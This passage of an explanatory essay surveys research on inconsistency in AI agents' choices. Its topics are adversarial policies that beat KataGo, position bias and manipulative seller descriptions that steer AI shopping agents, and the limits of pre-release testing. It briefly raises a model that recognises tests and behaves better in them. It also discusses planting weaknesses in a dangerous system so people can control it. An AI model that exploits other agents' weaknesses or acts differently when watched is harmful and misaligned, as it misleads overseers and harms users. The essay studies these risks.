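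Andrews hasn't tested the penalties in training. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, object that the penalties may disturb training in unexpected ways, that someone has to choose how heavily to weight them, and that the spending score depends too much on how the experimenter designs the test. They prefer to train on examples of consistent behaviour. They simulated 50,000 shoppers by drawing purchases at random and keeping each one only if it was consistent with the shopper's earlier purchases.

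After training on these shoppers, a forecasting model called Chronos-2 predicted real people's next choice in an investment experiment with 31% less error, and their choices over longer periods with 17% to 18% less. Only 20 of the 154 people were fully consistent. Consistent examples can therefore teach a model useful patterns, but Chronos-2 was predicting people's choices rather than making its own, so the result doesn't show that such training would make a language model's own choices more consistent.

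Rewarding a model for accurate forecasts may make it more consistent, even if consistency itself isn't rewarded. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Andrews, Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts reduced violations of Paleka and colleagues' checks. The painting example suggests why. Suppose such claims are true half the time, whatever the style of the question. A model that answers 80% to formal questions then has an average squared error of 0.34 on them, compared with 0.25 if it answers 50%. Unlike training to predict text, training on outcomes therefore pushes the model's formal and informal answers towards the same number.

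This works only if the style of the training questions is unrelated to their answers. Developers can ensure that by asking each question in several styles. It also requires questions whose answers become known in time for training, whereas a penalty for incoherence doesn't require known answers.

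## Could the remaining inconsistencies make AI systems unsafe?

A shopping agent can pay too much because a seller lied to it, because it misread a price, or because it favours whatever comes first on the page. Only the last is an inconsistency, since the agent would choose differently if the same products were listed in another order. A fully consistent agent could still act on a lie or misread a price, so making AI systems consistent would leave many of the harms below in place.

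### Opponents that learn an agent's habits

The dean and the bookmaker in the earlier examples already knew how the agent would choose. An opponent can also learn this from records of past behaviour. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained neural networks to do this with human choices. In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares, and before each choice the opponent secretly decided which squares would pay a cent. It had to give each square exactly 25 payments, but its training rewarded it whenever someone chose a particular target square.

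The researchers first trained a network to imitate 484 people who had done the task without an opponent, then trained the opponent against that network. The opponent learned to put payments on the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's payments when the person was unlikely to choose that square. For example, people who tried the other square and won nothing tended to go back to the target next time, so the opponent then put a payment on the other square. The 157 people who later faced the opponent chose the target 70% of the time.

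In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. Changing only the timing of the rare shapes raised average errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 rounds. In an investment game, people could send money to the opponent, which received three times the amount sent and decided how much to return. It returned a lot at first, then much less, and nothing in the last round.

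These people could lose to the opponent just by being predictable, without being inconsistent. Favouring the square that has produced a reward more often is a sensible response to misleading evidence, and it is reasonable to trust a partner who has repaid you. The opponent also had to be trained on the right kind of agent. One trained on a standard learning algorithm got that algorithm to choose the target 73% of the time, but the one trained on people got it to do so only 55% of the time.

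Even an agent far better than any human at its task can have habits like these. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring, which KataGo fails to predict. Trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, it won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version. It still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

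The opponent that beats KataGo plays so badly otherwise that amateurs beat it, while KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. This cycle is a pattern in the results of several players, each of whom might have perfectly consistent preferences, so it isn't evidence of a circular preference. KataGo loses because it misjudges whether some stones are safe, which is an ordinary mistake.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to its training, after which the original opponent never won. Retraining that opponent, using 8% as much computation as the defence had, raised its win rate to as much as 92%. For the other two defences, Tseng and colleagues put one program through nine rounds of attack and defence and built another on a different type of neural network. When the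 defended programs searched about 65,000 positions per move, newly trained opponents won 56% of games against the latest KataGo, 42% against the program trained over nine rounds, and 78% against the one with the different network.

Searching more positions per move helped the program against some attacks. After the program had nine rounds of practice, one opponent beat it 81% of the time when the program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when the program searched 4,096. Defending against an attack that had stopped changing also took little computation. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

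These opponents had a large advantage because they could practise for as long as they liked against a frozen copy of the program. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that keeps learning while the attacker does, and they mention other training methods that might leave fewer weaknesses, such as one used for a program that beat professional poker players. But Go should have been an easy case, because the rules allow few moves and the programs were already strong. It is hard to see why agents with more open-ended jobs would be safer by default.

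### What AI shoppers lose

AI agents that buy things are inconsistent in the strict sense. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a mock online shop page with eight products in two rows. They shuffled the products and varied prices, ratings and labels at random. All three models favoured the top row. They estimated that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left of eight identical products 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time.

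Moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "overall pick" label offset price increases of 65% to 138%. The largest of these figures probably extrapolate beyond the price changes in the experiment, but the results suggest that whoever arranges the page has a lot of influence over what the agent buys.

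Neither telling the models to ignore position nor replacing the page with a plain text list made much difference. Allouah and colleagues conclude that the problem has to be fixed in the design of the system. One simple design would shuffle the list five times, have the model choose a product each time, and buy the one it chose most often. This would take about five times as much computation.

Ordinary mistakes were less expensive. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o missed it more than a quarter of the time, which adds about 0.25% to the average price. It missed larger discounts less often. Newer models made fewer such mistakes, and the newest almost always followed a stated budget, colour or brand.

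Sellers can also influence an agent's choices by changing their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but one added 23.6 points. The agent was inconsistent if its choice changed when the new description only rephrased the old one, but the change may have been justified if the rewrite brought out something useful.

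In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) let AI customers negotiate with AI businesses in a simulated market. When the researchers gave each customer the three businesses that suited it best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did.

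Taking the first acceptable offer, which Simon called satisficing, saves effort when offers arrive in no particular order. It works badly once sellers know about it, because they can then compete on speed instead of price or quality.

Bansal and colleagues also list ways for a business to cheat, including fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. These might deceive even a consistent agent if it couldn't check the claims.

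*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that profit from AI shoppers' biases. A manipulative description has as little as 30% of its full effect where the shopper hardly looks, so the platform's ranking and the seller's tactics reinforce each other. But position affects the simulated shoppers' choices almost nine times as much as the whole usual range of quality and price, a figure taken from earlier studies of bias. The simulation is therefore a warning about what could happen if real AI shoppers are that biased, not evidence that they are.

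All these experiments used simulated markets, and most used models from 2025. The losses were overpayments rather than money pumps. The models Buchanan and Foster tested rarely had circular preferences, so a trader would struggle to profit from them through a cycle of trades, except with models that pay more for a mug than they ask for it. For now this is mainly a consumer problem. It would become a safety problem if agents with the same biases chose suppliers for a hospital or decided who could use a computer system, because anyone who controlled the order of the options could influence the decision.

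### Tests that don't predict behaviour

Developers test a model before they release it and expect it to behave similarly in use. But if its choices depend on wording, the test measures its behaviour only under the testers' wording. For example, a tester who measured the smaller Llama 3.1 model's attitude to risk under only one wording would be wrong about its attitude under other wordings.

Grouping questions can mislead testers in the same way. A test that put all of Andrews and Sarkar's related questions into one prompt would miss the incoherence that would appear if different users asked them separately.

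Ajayi and colleagues see this as a question of trust, since people can't rely on an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't help them predict its choice in a similar one. In their experiment, reasoning made models more predictable. With reasoning, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 kept the statements in the right order rose from 41% to 59%, and the smallest version's share rose from 25% to 58%. The middle version did better than both, reaching 74% with reasoning, so developers can't assume that a larger model will be easier to predict.

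Even perfect consistency would not make tests a complete guide. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give an example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works for ordinary patients and always picks the one it believes is better. A hospital now wants to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure. Two theories of how the treatments work fit every test result, but they disagree about the new patients:

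| | Treatment A succeeds | Treatment B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, under either theory | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, under theory 1 | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, under theory 2 | 80% | 40% |

The AI will give the new patients treatment B if it believes theory 1 and treatment A if it believes theory 2. We can't tell from its past choices which theory it believes, because both theories recommend B for ordinary patients. Bellot and colleagues prove that tests can sometimes rule out a decision in a new setting, and that this is easier when the new condition was already common in the tests. In this example, the tests can't rule out either treatment.

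Inconsistency adds to this problem, but testers can catch some of it by asking each question in many ways. This works for common wordings and much less well for rare ones. If one wording in a thousand leads to a dangerous answer, a test with 100 random wordings will miss it about 90% of the time. Among millions of users, some will find it by accident, and an opponent can search for it, as the Go opponents did.

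A model that recognized tests and behaved better in them would be a different problem, because it could be entirely consistent. Being tested and being in use are different situations, and a model with bad goals would have a reason to treat them differently.

### One weakness in many copies

An opponent who finds a weakness in a language model once can use it against every copy, because all the copies behave the same way, whereas someone who finds a person's bad habit can profit only from that person.

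This also weakens the defence of keeping a running total of stakes and checking when the total passes a threshold. The opponent in the earlier example, who took 12 cents per trade, could trade once with each of a million copies and take $120,000 without any copy reaching the threshold. If the copies shared their records, the second trade would trigger a check, and one repair could protect them all.

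Separately built systems can share weaknesses too. Human experts have used the attack on KataGo to beat several other superhuman Go programs. Since changing the type of network didn't remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that it arises because all these programs learn by playing against themselves.

Shared habits can also do harm without any opponent. Unrelated mistakes by a thousand shoppers partly cancel out across the market, but identical mistakes add up. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same fitness watch 45% of the time, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Such an update could suddenly change the sales of many firms whose products had stayed the same. Buchanan and Foster similarly point out that an attitude to risk affects a whole market when many agents share it. The problem in that case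 is that the agents share the attitude, even though it can be perfectly consistent.

Differences between companies' models limit some of this risk. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column of the page and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, so no single position would work equally well for a seller with both models. A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, which is impossible with people. The Go results suggest that such corrections work well against a known attack but poorly against an opponent that keeps looking for new ones.

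### Can a very capable system keep a foolish weakness?

Casper (2020) argues in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* that these weaknesses might persist as AI improves. According to Casper's hypothesis, even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw in how it makes decisions, introduced by its training or design. The flaw would cause obvious failures in rare situations but hardly affect the system's performance elsewhere.

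One of Casper's examples is a money pump with two envelopes. Each contains at least $8, and one contains twice as much as the other. The agent holds one and reasons that the other is equally likely to contain double or half as much, for an average of 1.25 times what it has. It therefore expects to gain at least $2 by swapping, so it pays $1 to swap. It then pays $1 to swap back for the same reason. Its mistake is to treat double and half as equally likely whatever amount it is holding. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, a swap is equally likely to gain or lose $10. An agent with this flaw could do very well for years if it never faced this kind of choice.

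Casper's evidence consists of puzzles like this one rather than experiments on AI systems. KataGo is better evidence that a superhuman system can keep a foolish weakness despite repeated attempts to remove it. But that weakness concerns Go stones rather than how to make decisions, and KataGo can't read about it, as a more general system could. Casper accepts that a system might overcome a flaw by learning about it or by building a successor without it. An agent can often foresee that its decision rule will fail in some situation, and would then choose a different rule for its successor.

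Casper writes that the hypothesis would be false if people could rarely or never build a very capable system with such a flaw. This is hard to refute because the hypothesis requires only that such systems be possible. It would be more useful to ask whether the flaws would last in practice. Researchers could test this by training a flaw into a capable model, continuing its ordinary training, giving it papers that describe the flaw, and then having it train a successor. The hypothesis would look much stronger if the flaw survived all this, but it would matter little for advanced AI if the flaw usually vanished as soon as the model read about it.

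### When inconsistency limits the damage

Inconsistency might also protect people from a system with harmful goals. If its choices keep changing, it may undo its own progress, and a long plan gives it many chances to do so. But a system that catches most of its errors can still succeed. The same errors would also spoil useful plans just as often, and they would do little to prevent harm that takes only one step.

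Casper considers deliberately planting weaknesses in a dangerous system to help people control it, but sees two problems with using bad bets for this. First, bad bets work only if the system follows the rules of the game. A system that could take both envelopes has no reason to pay for a swap. Second, a real reward could persuade the system to do anything a bad bet could.

Removing inconsistencies doesn't make a system's goals better. Ajayi and colleagues say that a trustworthy agent needs values that are reasonable as well as coherent, and training can make values coherent without making them reasonable. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have whatever attitude to risk they chose, and its choices closely matched their targets. A developer could use the same method to make a model consistently take reckless risks.

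The effect of exploiting a habit also depends on the exploiter's aim. In the investment game, Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second opponent to make both players' earnings as equal as possible. It also began with generous repayments to build trust, then repaid people in proportion to what they had invested. The gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with the first opponent, which kept as much as it could.
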